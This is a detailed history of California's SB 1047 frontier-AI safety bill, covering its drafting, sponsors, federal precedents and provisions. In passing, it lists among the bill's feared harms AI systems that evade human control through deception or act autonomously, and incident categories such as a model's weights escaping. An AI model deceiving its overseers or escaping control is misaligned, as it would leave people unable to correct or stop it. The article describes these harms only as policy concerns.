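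In January 2026 the publisher of Werner's article added a note that SB 294 "failed to advance" in the 2023–2024 session and did not become law. The AI text did stop after one day in print, without a hearing or a vote, but the note omits that SB 294 later passed the Senate with different contents and that the AI proposal continued under another number. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, with safety duties for the developers of the largest models and CalCompute still attached, and that bill passed both houses. The 31 to 7 vote recorded under SB 294 was on health insurance, so it is not evidence of senators' views on AI.

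## The sponsors and the drafting of SB 1047, autumn 2023 to February 2024

Scott Wiener's 2023 outline, SB 294, was about three pages long and gave no compute figure. After publishing it, he approached the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action because he wanted help turning it into detailed legislation, according to Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel. The three organisations helped him develop the outline into SB 1047 and became the bill's sponsors. The bill he introduced on 7 February 2024 was nineteen pages long, with a compute threshold, a new state office and penalties of up to 30% of what a model cost to develop.

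### The three sponsors

The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Center's founder and director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI researcher who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. He told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity like the Center can do. Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a spring 2024 podcast interview, that the Center created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, were sending it many inquiries and it wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work.

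Calvin wanted the bill to prevent catastrophes. He doubted that companies would keep up voluntary testing under commercial pressure to release models quickly. In August 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, another podcast, that the bill gave legal force to safety promises AI companies had already made. The dangers he listed were mass-casualty weapons, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that cause havoc on their own while evading human control. The bill's definition of a hazardous capability covered the same three, plus any threat of comparable severity. Its rules on testing and safety plans depended on that definition.

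Encode Justice is a youth organisation started by a group of teenagers, with Sneha Revanur as founder and president. By 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people, according to Astral Codex Ten. SB 1047 has no clause specifically about young people, but Revanur argued that its guardrails would protect her generation and later ones from the risks of large AI systems. Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, likewise warned after the veto that young people could inherit the costs of "what gets broken along the way". The dangers he named, such as biological weapons and a shutdown of the power grid, were close to those Calvin named, so the same safety rules addressed both groups' concerns.

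Revanur said that the bill had "youth input embedded" in it, but she did not name a provision that came from her group. Her entry in CalMatters' database of legislative testimony lists her as a witness on the bill on 2 April and 18 June 2024.

Economic Security California Action had a different main worry about AI, which was that a few large companies controlled it. The group belongs to a national progressive organisation that campaigns to give ordinary Americans more economic power. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with CalCompute and presented safety testing as the other half of the bill. Its director, Teri Olle, argued that people with brilliant ideas in science or medicine could not pursue them because they lacked the computing power and money.

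Several provisions besides CalCompute fit that aim. The bill required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform price lists, and barred them from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices. The new Frontier Model Division would have monitored how well the markets for AI models were working. In a commentary that CalMatters (2025) published after the veto, a writer from the Economic Security Project called CalCompute an important proposal that deserved continued attention.

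Supporters of the bill told Astral Codex Ten that someone had apparently made a deal to combine the wish lists of Economic Security California Action and the AI safety advocates. If so, the deal probably came before the sponsorship, because SB 294 already contained both CalCompute and the safety rules, and Calvin said that Wiener recruited the sponsors afterwards. The group is more likely to have added the pricing rules than CalCompute. Wiener's office had not mentioned prices when it announced SB 294, and Economic Security California Action advertised fair and transparent pricing as soon as SB 1047 appeared.

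### From SB 294 to SB 1047

Most of the main parts of SB 1047 were already in the outline, and over the winter the drafters mostly replaced general aims with rules that a court could apply. The left column below follows the announcement of SB 294 by Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the right column follows the text introduced on 7 February 2024.

| | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047 as introduced |
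|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above an unstated amount of computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance |
| Dangers | Malicious use and unintended consequences that threaten public safety | Mass-casualty weapons; $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or from a model's own criminal conduct; comparable threats |
| State body | An unnamed reviewing body | The Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
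| Liability | "Strong liability", with no penalties specified | Lawsuits by the Attorney General; penalties of up to 10% of development cost, excluding labor, then up to 30% |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks, with no details | Records of identity, payment and access, which the operator keeps for seven years |
| CalCompute | A cluster in the public university system | A cluster that the Department of Technology would commission, once a state budget funded it |

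Senator Scott Wiener chose the compute threshold himself. His office estimated that training a model above the threshold would cost more than $100 million, and said that such a model would be substantially more powerful than any in existence. By that account, the bill would not have covered any model already on the market.

The safety plans changed most from SB 294, which had let each developer decide how strong its plan would be. SB 1047 set minimum contents. A developer's safety and security protocol had to identify tests and results that would be enough to rule out dangerous abilities, describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it, and state the conditions that would require a full shutdown.

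Wiener's office had also promised liability for "foreseeable safety risks" in 2023 without defining the term. SB 1047 defined foreseeability, though for a narrower purpose. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that it could rule out dangerous abilities in a model, a step called a positive safety determination. The exemption did not protect a developer that had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by any of several listed parties, including other developers of comparable models, the federal AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Division. A company would therefore have had to keep up with what its competitors and the state and federal governments were finding.

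Other provisions had no counterpart in the 2023 announcement. Developers would have to be able to shut a model down, and could not retaliate against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. A false certification could be perjury. The Division would issue guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency, and would appoint a committee on open-source AI, whose tasks would include advising on tax credits for developers of smaller open models.

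SB 1047 left out two aims of SB 294, limiting job losses and sharing the economic gains from AI. It still addressed foreign adversaries indirectly, through a duty to protect models from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups.

SB 1047 described CalCompute in more detail than SB 294 had, but made its creation conditional on funding in a later budget. The bill left consultants to propose which projects could use CalCompute and, like SB 294, left open whether ordinary startups would qualify.

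### What Wiener turned down

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, which he published on 20 May 2024, Wiener listed three ideas he had "personally rejected" because he wanted light-touch regulation: making developers automatically liable for any damage their models caused, however careful they had been; requiring a state license before a company could release a frontier model; and letting any member of the public sue a developer for harm. He attributed the ideas to unnamed "major voices in the AI space" and did not say when he had rejected them.

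The bill as introduced is consistent with his account. It required no license, and only the Attorney General could sue to enforce its safety rules. Developers still could not train or release a covered model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Unlike under a licensing system, the company would make that judgment itself, and the state could challenge it in court.

The bill gave the public no new right to sue, but California's ordinary negligence law already let people sue a developer whose carelessness injured them, as Wiener emphasised in his letter. The bill could still have influenced how juries decided such cases. It required the Division to write model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a model's hazardous capabilities had injured. Jurors would have considered, among other things, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors.

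Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI safety community wanted stronger measures, including licensing, strict liability and government testing of models. He did not say whether the Action Fund had asked Wiener for any of these measures, so the letter does not show that Wiener overruled a sponsor.

### Who wrote the text

The Legislature's lawyers handled the formal drafting, as they do for any California bill. The dispute was over who supplied the substance. Calvin gave much the same account in both interviews. He said the sponsors provided technical advice and feedback on the wording, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He added that Wiener was deeply involved in the details, which some legislators leave to their staff and outside allies.

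Critics thought this understated the Center's role. Brandon Gorrell argued in Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". He cited Calvin's podcast remarks and a detailed thread in which Hendrycks explained and defended the provisions shortly after the bill was introduced. After hearing from Calvin, Pirate Wires corrected its sequence of events. In the corrected version, Wiener contacted the Center, the Center set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill.

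Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, repeated the charge in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He called Hendrycks the bill's "intellectual driving force" and traced its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million. It had also given $500,000 to California YIMBY, a pro-housing group that sponsored an earlier housing bill of Wiener's.

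These articles add little to what Calvin had already said about who drafted the text. Gorrell relied mainly on Calvin's interview, and Ball referred readers to Pirate Wires for the details. Neither identified a clause that the Center had written. The housing grants show that Wiener and the Center shared a funder, but that is not evidence that anyone discussed AI with him.

Other accounts do support a substantial role for the sponsors. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" the bill, though she did not say how she knew. Astral Codex Ten, which favored the bill, said that much of the bill's detail came from the three sponsors.

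Wiener gave differing accounts of who designed the bill. In his May letter, which defended the bill as light-touch, he wrote that "my team and I" had designed the framework. After the veto, while defending the bill's scientific basis in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. Both statements can be true if his office chose the approach and outside experts supplied much of the detail, which is also Calvin's account.

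The bill texts suggest that the Center for AI Safety did not control what went into SB 1047. Testing, identity checks, liability and CalCompute were all in SB 294, and Wiener's office named only the Alignment Research Center as an adviser on that bill. According to Ball, the Center for AI Safety proposed strict rules in early 2024 for models trained with more than 10²³ operations. SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher. The Center may have accepted a higher figure to get a bill passed, but the gap is hard to explain if it was writing its own policy into law. The sponsors helped to write the bill, as California sponsors often do, but Wiener had settled its main outline before they joined. The public evidence does not show which of them wrote which provision.

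Ball's complaint about whom Wiener listened to is stronger. He noted that the U.S. Senate had held forums with more than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups, and had come away less inclined to regulate AI models quickly. He thought Sacramento had heard mainly from people who already feared catastrophe. Wiener could reply that he had published his outline nearly five months before introducing the bill to collect objections, and that he had relied heavily on advice from academics and from companies large and small. Yet he wrote in May that he had met many people from the open-source, startup and academic communities since the bill began attracting attention online. For at least some of those critics, the real negotiation started only after the bill had a full text.

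### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, which makes tools for assessing the security of AI models. The company launched publicly on 16 July 2024, two weeks after he testified for SB 1047 before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024) published Gorrell's article, which argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market for compliance services that his own bill would create.

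By then the bill required outside audits of developers. Hendrycks replied that these would resemble an accounting firm's work, checking whether a company had done what it said rather than whether its testing was good enough, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Gorrell answered that an auditor would need data from the kind of testing tool Gray Swan sold, so the company could benefit without auditing anyone.

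The bill's first version gives some support to Gorrell's point. Developers' tests had to take account of fine-tuning by "third-party experts" trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, work that a security company could sell. But the bill covered only a handful of very large developers, and Wiener said many of them were already doing this kind of testing, so the additional demand might have been small.

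In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047, said that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the shares were worth about $20 million, which is hard to check because Gray Swan is a young private company.

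Hendrycks gave up the shares before either house took its final vote, though he had held them while the bill was in committee. Ball acknowledged the decision but thought the episode showed how easily such conflicts arise when one person does research, runs a startup and promotes legislation. He also argued that people who help write a law are well placed to become its gatekeepers, a concern that selling shares does not address. Under the February text, developers had to follow guidance that included safety practices that experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector" generally recognised. The Center for AI Safety could have influenced those standards whether or not its director owned part of a testing company.

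## Federal and industry rules the draft drew on

Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as a way to write existing good practice into law, and much of the February 2024 text had precedents. The drafters took their compute threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and their list of records on cloud customers matches the order's almost word for word. Other provisions resembled federal guidance, promises companies had made at the White House, the companies' own safety policies and a Stanford proposal for public computing. The drafters usually changed what they took, most often by making voluntary measures mandatory.

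| Provision of SB 1047 | Precedent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Triggered safety duties as well as reports; also covered models of similar performance; no lower threshold for biological models |
| Hazardous capabilities | The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model | Minimum harms of mass casualties or $500 million |
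| Identity checks on cloud customers | Executive orders of January 2021 and October 2023 | Covered American customers as well as foreign ones |
| Duty to follow "covered guidance" | Risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), January 2023 | Made voluntary guidance compulsory |
| Testing and protection of weights | White House commitments, July 2023 | Applied to every covered developer, with penalties |
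| Safety and security protocol | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, September and December 2023 | The state set minimum contents and received a copy |
| CalCompute | Stanford's National Research Cloud proposal | State ownership; access for startups and community groups |
| Definition of AI | Federal law of 2020, then an international definition of 2023 | Shortened, then combined with NIST's wording |

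Biden's executive order came too late to influence SB 294, which already had a compute threshold and identity checks when its text appeared on 13 September 2023. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, took a number for the threshold and wording for the checks from the order.

### The compute threshold

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers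 deliberately look for dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023).

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ threshold. The bill's definition of a computing cluster repeated the order's figures for network speed and peak capacity but dropped its condition that all the machines be in one data center, so an operator could not have escaped the rules by spreading a cluster across neighboring buildings with fast connections.

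The drafters also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. A specialised model that designs proteins may need far less computing power than a chatbot. The order required developers to report such models above 10²³ operations, but SB 1047 covered them only if their general abilities matched those of much larger models. This gap is surprising in a bill whose first listed danger was mass-casualty weapons, but it helped Wiener argue that the bill affected only a handful of companies.

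The executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was a placeholder that the Commerce Department could replace at any time. The February version of SB 1047 put that number in statute and gave no official the power to revise it. The bill also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so smaller models would have come under the law as training became more efficient. Judiciary Committee staff objected that the text did not say who would choose the benchmarks, and later versions used a minimum training cost instead.

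Wiener told the committee that he believed the largest models so far had used only about 10²⁵ operations, and that safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He thought the threshold was the right place to start testing because a model ten times larger might have such capabilities, and nobody could rule that out without testing it. The European Union was more cautious, setting the comparable threshold in its AI Act at 10²⁵, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

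The drafters' biggest change was to the consequences of crossing the threshold. The executive order required companies to report their tests to the government but not to run any. Until NIST published testing guidance, a company had to describe only the red-teaming it had already done. The reporting rules gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release. Under SB 1047, the same figure triggered duties on security, shutdown and safety protocols, and a ban on training or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, endorsed the bill in the launch announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, saying that it "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off".

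SB 1047 was more lenient in one way, because a positive safety determination lifted most of its duties. The order had no such exemption.

The bill's list of dangers also resembles the order's. The order described models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. SB 1047 covered the same weapons and cyberattacks, but replaced evading control with crimes that a model commits on its own. The bill also set minimum harms of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, while the order described only what models could do. These minimums kept minor harms out of the bill but made testing harder, because a tester can check whether a model finds security flaws but can only estimate how much damage an attacker would do with them.

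### Identity checks on cloud customers

Federal work on customer identity checks began well before SB 294. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. According to the Federal Register (2024), the rules had to specify acceptable documents, the records companies must keep, and limits on who else could see them. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 but had still not proposed a rule when Wiener published SB 294 two years later. The checks in SB 294 could therefore have come from the 2021 order, but not from Biden's, which came later.

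Biden's order extended this work to AI. It directed Commerce to propose that cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also listed the records that foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to keep on their customers, including payment details, contact information, and the IP address and time of each login. SB 1047 repeated most of that list almost word for word, including the phrase "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier".

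The proposed federal rule appeared on 29 January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024), nine days before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The list had been public since October 2023, so the drafters did not need the rule to write their own version.

Federal checks applied only to foreign customers, partly because they rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which concerns threats from abroad. SB 1047 covered every customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Cloud companies would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose and be able to shut down the cluster in an emergency.

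Other parts of the bill were weaker than the federal plan. Cloud companies would have had to keep records for seven years and hand them over if the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General asked, but they would not have had to report each training run. The February text also did not include the order's requirement to limit third parties' access to the records.

### NIST's framework and the definition of AI

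NIST, the federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks, including harm to individuals and the environment. Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce a companion guide for generative AI and guidelines for red-teaming.

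SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophic risks, but it would have made NIST's advice on them binding. The February text defined "covered guidance" as applicable guidance from NIST and the Division, industry best practices, and the standards of recognised standards bodies. It required developers to consider all of this guidance when deciding whether they could rule out dangerous abilities in a model, and to implement it if they could not. NIST's future guidance would have become law in California without a vote by any legislature. NIST might also have written more cautiously if it knew that a state could sue companies for ignoring its advice.

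Wiener's office said SB 1047 would help codify the best practices of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which would develop ways to measure and test AI. But NIST launched the consortium the same day, so it had not yet produced any best practices. The industry coalition opposing the bill suggested waiting until the federal AI Safety Institute finished its work. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the bill's definition was deliberately open-ended because the field would keep changing. That was a reasonable answer for later years, but it did not explain what a company should do in the first year.

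The drafters also used federal wording to define AI. The February definition, a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", was a shortened version of one in a 2020 federal law that Biden's order had also adopted. It suits software that scores loan applications better than a chatbot, which mainly produces text. In late 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had revised its own definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content, for "explicit or implicit" objectives.

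Wiener's amendments of 20 March gave SB 1047 a definition of AI close to the one in the European Union's AI Act, which follows the OECD's. The Judiciary Committee then worked out a slightly different version with Wiener and others, adding the word "engineered" from NIST's definition. Dozens of AI bills were before the Legislature, and committee staff wanted them to share one definition that matched international usage. The change hardly affected which models SB 1047 covered, because that depended on the compute threshold.

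### The companies' own promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that it was "vital" for companies working on the most powerful models to follow safety requirements, including testing before release and publishing the results.

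SB 294 went beyond the commitments in one respect. It would have required companies to say in advance how they would respond to signs of danger. In mid-September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that AI labs would have to "practice responsible scaling". Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from a leading developer, on 19 September, six days after the text of SB 294 appeared. OpenAI published a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December.

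Wiener therefore could not have modelled SB 294 on either published policy. The Alignment Research Center, which advised on SB 294, is a more likely link. Its evaluation team was encouraging companies to adopt such policies and published its own explanation of them a week after Anthropic published its policy.

SB 1047's drafters could have read both company policies. Anthropic's set out safety levels, loosely modelled on those of biological laboratories, and committed the company to pausing training if it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. OpenAI's rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity, and allowed release only of models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. SB 1047's safety protocol similarly set tests and shutdown conditions in advance, but the bill also required the developer to give the Division a copy, review the protocol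 every year, and report any changes within ten business days.

### Did the bill only make promises binding?

Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices" that leading developers had pioneered. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and what developers "already claim to implement". The White House document said the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

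The claim is accurate for testing before release and for protecting weights, although the bill added detail on how to test. Its ban on training or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was similar to promises in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. But those companies had set their own limits, whereas under SB 1047 a court could decide which risks were unreasonable. Meta and other developers without a published policy of this kind would have faced a new restriction.

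Several other duties had no equivalent in the White House commitments:

- **Shutdown.** A developer had to be able to stop a model promptly, including every copy and derivative on computers in its possession or under its control.
- **Certification.** A developer that made a positive safety determination before training had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. For a model without one, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a certification every year. It had to assess the risk that the company's own safety protocol would fail.
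- **Incident reports.** A developer had 72 hours to tell the Division about events such as the theft of a model's weights or a sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour that no user had requested.

Enforcement was the largest addition. The bill as introduced provided that the Attorney General "shall" sue anyone reasonably suspected of a violation. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labor, a court could impose a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. It could also order the company to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The court could impose the financial penalties even without such harm or threat.

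The industry coalition told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments", federal guidance or other countries' laws. It was right about the commitments and guidance, but its claim about foreign law is weaker because the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act, which set a lower computing threshold. The coalition also objected that the bill would cover fine-tuning by customers. The February text placed its main duties on the developer of the original model and excluded application developers and end users from the definition of "developer". But the original developer also had to take reasonable steps to stop others from turning its model into a dangerous one, which is hard to do after releasing the weights.

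Supporters could fairly say the leading companies had already promised to do much of the work the bill required, but they understated how much the bill would change the consequences of doing that work badly. A company can rewrite its policy when a deadline or a competitor makes it inconvenient, and the bill was largely meant to remove that freedom.

### The National Research Cloud

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a National Research Cloud in 2020 to give academics the computing power that only large companies could afford. Congress set up a task force to plan it, and Biden's executive order called for a pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched on 24 January 2024, two weeks before SB 1047 was introduced. The idea had been public for three years when Wiener's office cited it as the basis for CalCompute in SB 294. Government Technology described CalCompute at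 the time as a state version of a national research cloud.

The Judiciary Committee's analysis quoted *Washington Post* figures on the gap between industry and universities that such a cloud was meant to narrow. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three.

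The federal pilot relied on resources contributed by agencies and companies, but SB 1047 called for CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted" platform. Its main purposes would be "equitable innovation" and research on the safe deployment of large models, a narrower focus than general academic research. Wiener's office also promised access for startups and community groups. The bill let the state accept private donations for the project. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned that the money would probably come from the large technology companies the bill regulated, and that they could gain influence over the project.

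### What became of these rules

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If SB 1047 had become law as introduced, its compute threshold and list of cloud records would have survived because they were in the bill's text. The duty to follow NIST guidance would have depended on what the new administration wanted NIST to publish. The bill also used the federal AI Safety Institute's findings to help determine which risks a developer should have foreseen. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

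The cloud rule seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted in a March 2025 copy. A federal notice on govinfo from the same month lists both orders but describes only Biden's as revoked, so the 2021 order behind the rule was apparently still in effect.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government will use a classified test of a model's cyber abilities to decide which models the order covers, so it no longer relies on a compute figure. Participation is voluntary, so a major developer could refuse. However, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with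 advanced cyber abilities.

The companies remained free to loosen their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, stating that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

California later made part of this practice compulsory. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also revived CalCompute, which again depends on funding in a later budget.

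## Introduction and the Senate Judiciary Committee, February to April 2024

As introduced by Scott Wiener on 7 February 2024, the bill placed duties on AI developers before training a model, after training it and before releasing it. The extent of those duties depended mostly on whether the developer could certify that the model was not dangerous. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee a week later, and the committee heard it on 2 April, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Wiener had already rewritten parts of the bill before the hearing, where the committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, listed remaining problems and Wiener agreed to work on them.

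### Which models the bill covered

The February text covered models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and those likely to score about as well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

The bill's main duties did not apply to derivative models, which the text defined as copies of another model, modified or not, and combinations of a model with other software. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model would not have had to write a safety protocol for it, unlike a company that trained a model of that size from scratch.

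The duties were meant to address "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to cause one of the bill's critical harms and the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A chatbot that only repeated information from a library book would not have met that condition. But a developer could not have excused its model because a rival's covered model gave the same help, since the comparison was with having no covered model at all.

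Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told POLITICO that the sponsors had discussed a wider bill, with rules on election interference and a right for individuals to sue, but settled on covering the biggest harms "in a politically reasonable way" (Eric He, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, 2024). The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but thought its threshold for harm was too high. It asked the Judiciary Committee to drop the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and to count property damage from weapons of mass destruction as well as mass casualties.

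### The positive safety determination

Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination, which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes, such as further training, access to new tools, or removal of the model's safeguards.

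Because a developer cannot test a model before it exists, the bill allowed a positive safety determination if the developer expected the new model to score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark. The reference could be a model not covered by the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that already had a positive safety determination. A covered model would seldom have scored below one too small to be covered, and no covered model could serve as a reference until a developer had trained one, tested it and found it safe. The first company past the threshold would therefore almost certainly have had to take on the full duties.

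A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury.

The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train and test a model to rule out dangerous abilities, but could not train it until they had ruled them out. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill, and that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out those abilities. If it could not, it could still train the model after putting safeguards in place. Staff expected most developers to be in that position.

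The staff were right about the text, but their answer meant that companies could rarely have used the exemption before training. The bill also banned training a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which raised a similar difficulty because the company would have had to judge a model it had not built.

### From training to release

A developer without a determination had to have its security, shutdown and safety measures in place before it started training. Its safety and security protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from such a model. The protocol had to be objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and the developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

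After training, the developer would run the tests in its protocol. If the results were good enough, it could then make the positive safety determination, and would have to send the Division its methods and results no later than 30 days after release.

If they were not, the company could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. The safeguards had to prevent people from using the model to cause a critical harm, or from turning it into a derivative that caused one. They also had to let investigators trace the model's actions, as far as reasonably possible, to the model and the user responsible.

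The yearly certificate for a model without a determination had to describe the model's known or likely hazardous capabilities.

The duty to report safety incidents went further, because it applied to every covered model, including those with a positive safety determination. There were four kinds of incident:

- sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had requested
- theft, release or escape of the model's weights
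- critical failure of the controls that limited access to a hazardous capability
- unauthorised use of such a capability

The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Division about an incident, starting when it learned of the incident or of facts that gave it good reason to believe one had happened. A company that had ruled out danger would therefore have had to report evidence that it was wrong.

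### The Division, the cloud companies and the penalties

The Frontier Model Division would have charged developers fees to cover its costs. It would have published summaries of the annual certificates and anonymised incident reports, and run confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law. It could also have accredited outside firms to certify that developers were following its standards. The text gave it no power to inspect a company or block a model, but it could advise the Attorney General if it suspected a violation.

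The bill required developers to audit their own compliance, using outsiders only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute thought this too weak, writing that Big Tech companies "should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the Division to carry out audits or to certify independent auditors whom developers would have to use. Judiciary Committee staff agreed that independent audits might be critical, given the technical skill that oversight would require.

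The bill required cloud companies to repeat their identity checks on customers every year. Its drafting was loose in places. For example, it required the date and time of every login by a "prospective customer", who would not have logged in yet.

Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, defended the rule on uniform prices. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could give some competitors better deals than others because they controlled access to cloud computing and large models and also owned businesses that depended on both.

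Penalties could reach 10% of a model's development cost, or 30% for later violations, with no dollar limit. The same ceiling applied to every violation, so a late incident report could in principle carry as large a penalty as a reckless release. The bill had no rule for applying the ceiling to a cloud company, which had not developed the model. Courts could also award damages to victims and order a full shutdown. They had to hold a company's affiliates liable as well if the company had deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate a judgment.

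### What changed on 20 March

Wiener amended the bill two weeks before the hearing. The table sets the February wording beside the March version that committee staff analysed.

| Subject | 7 February | 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | A system that infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Models of similar performance | Similar benchmark scores, or similar general capability | Trained with enough compute to be likely to match a 10²⁶ model of 2024 |
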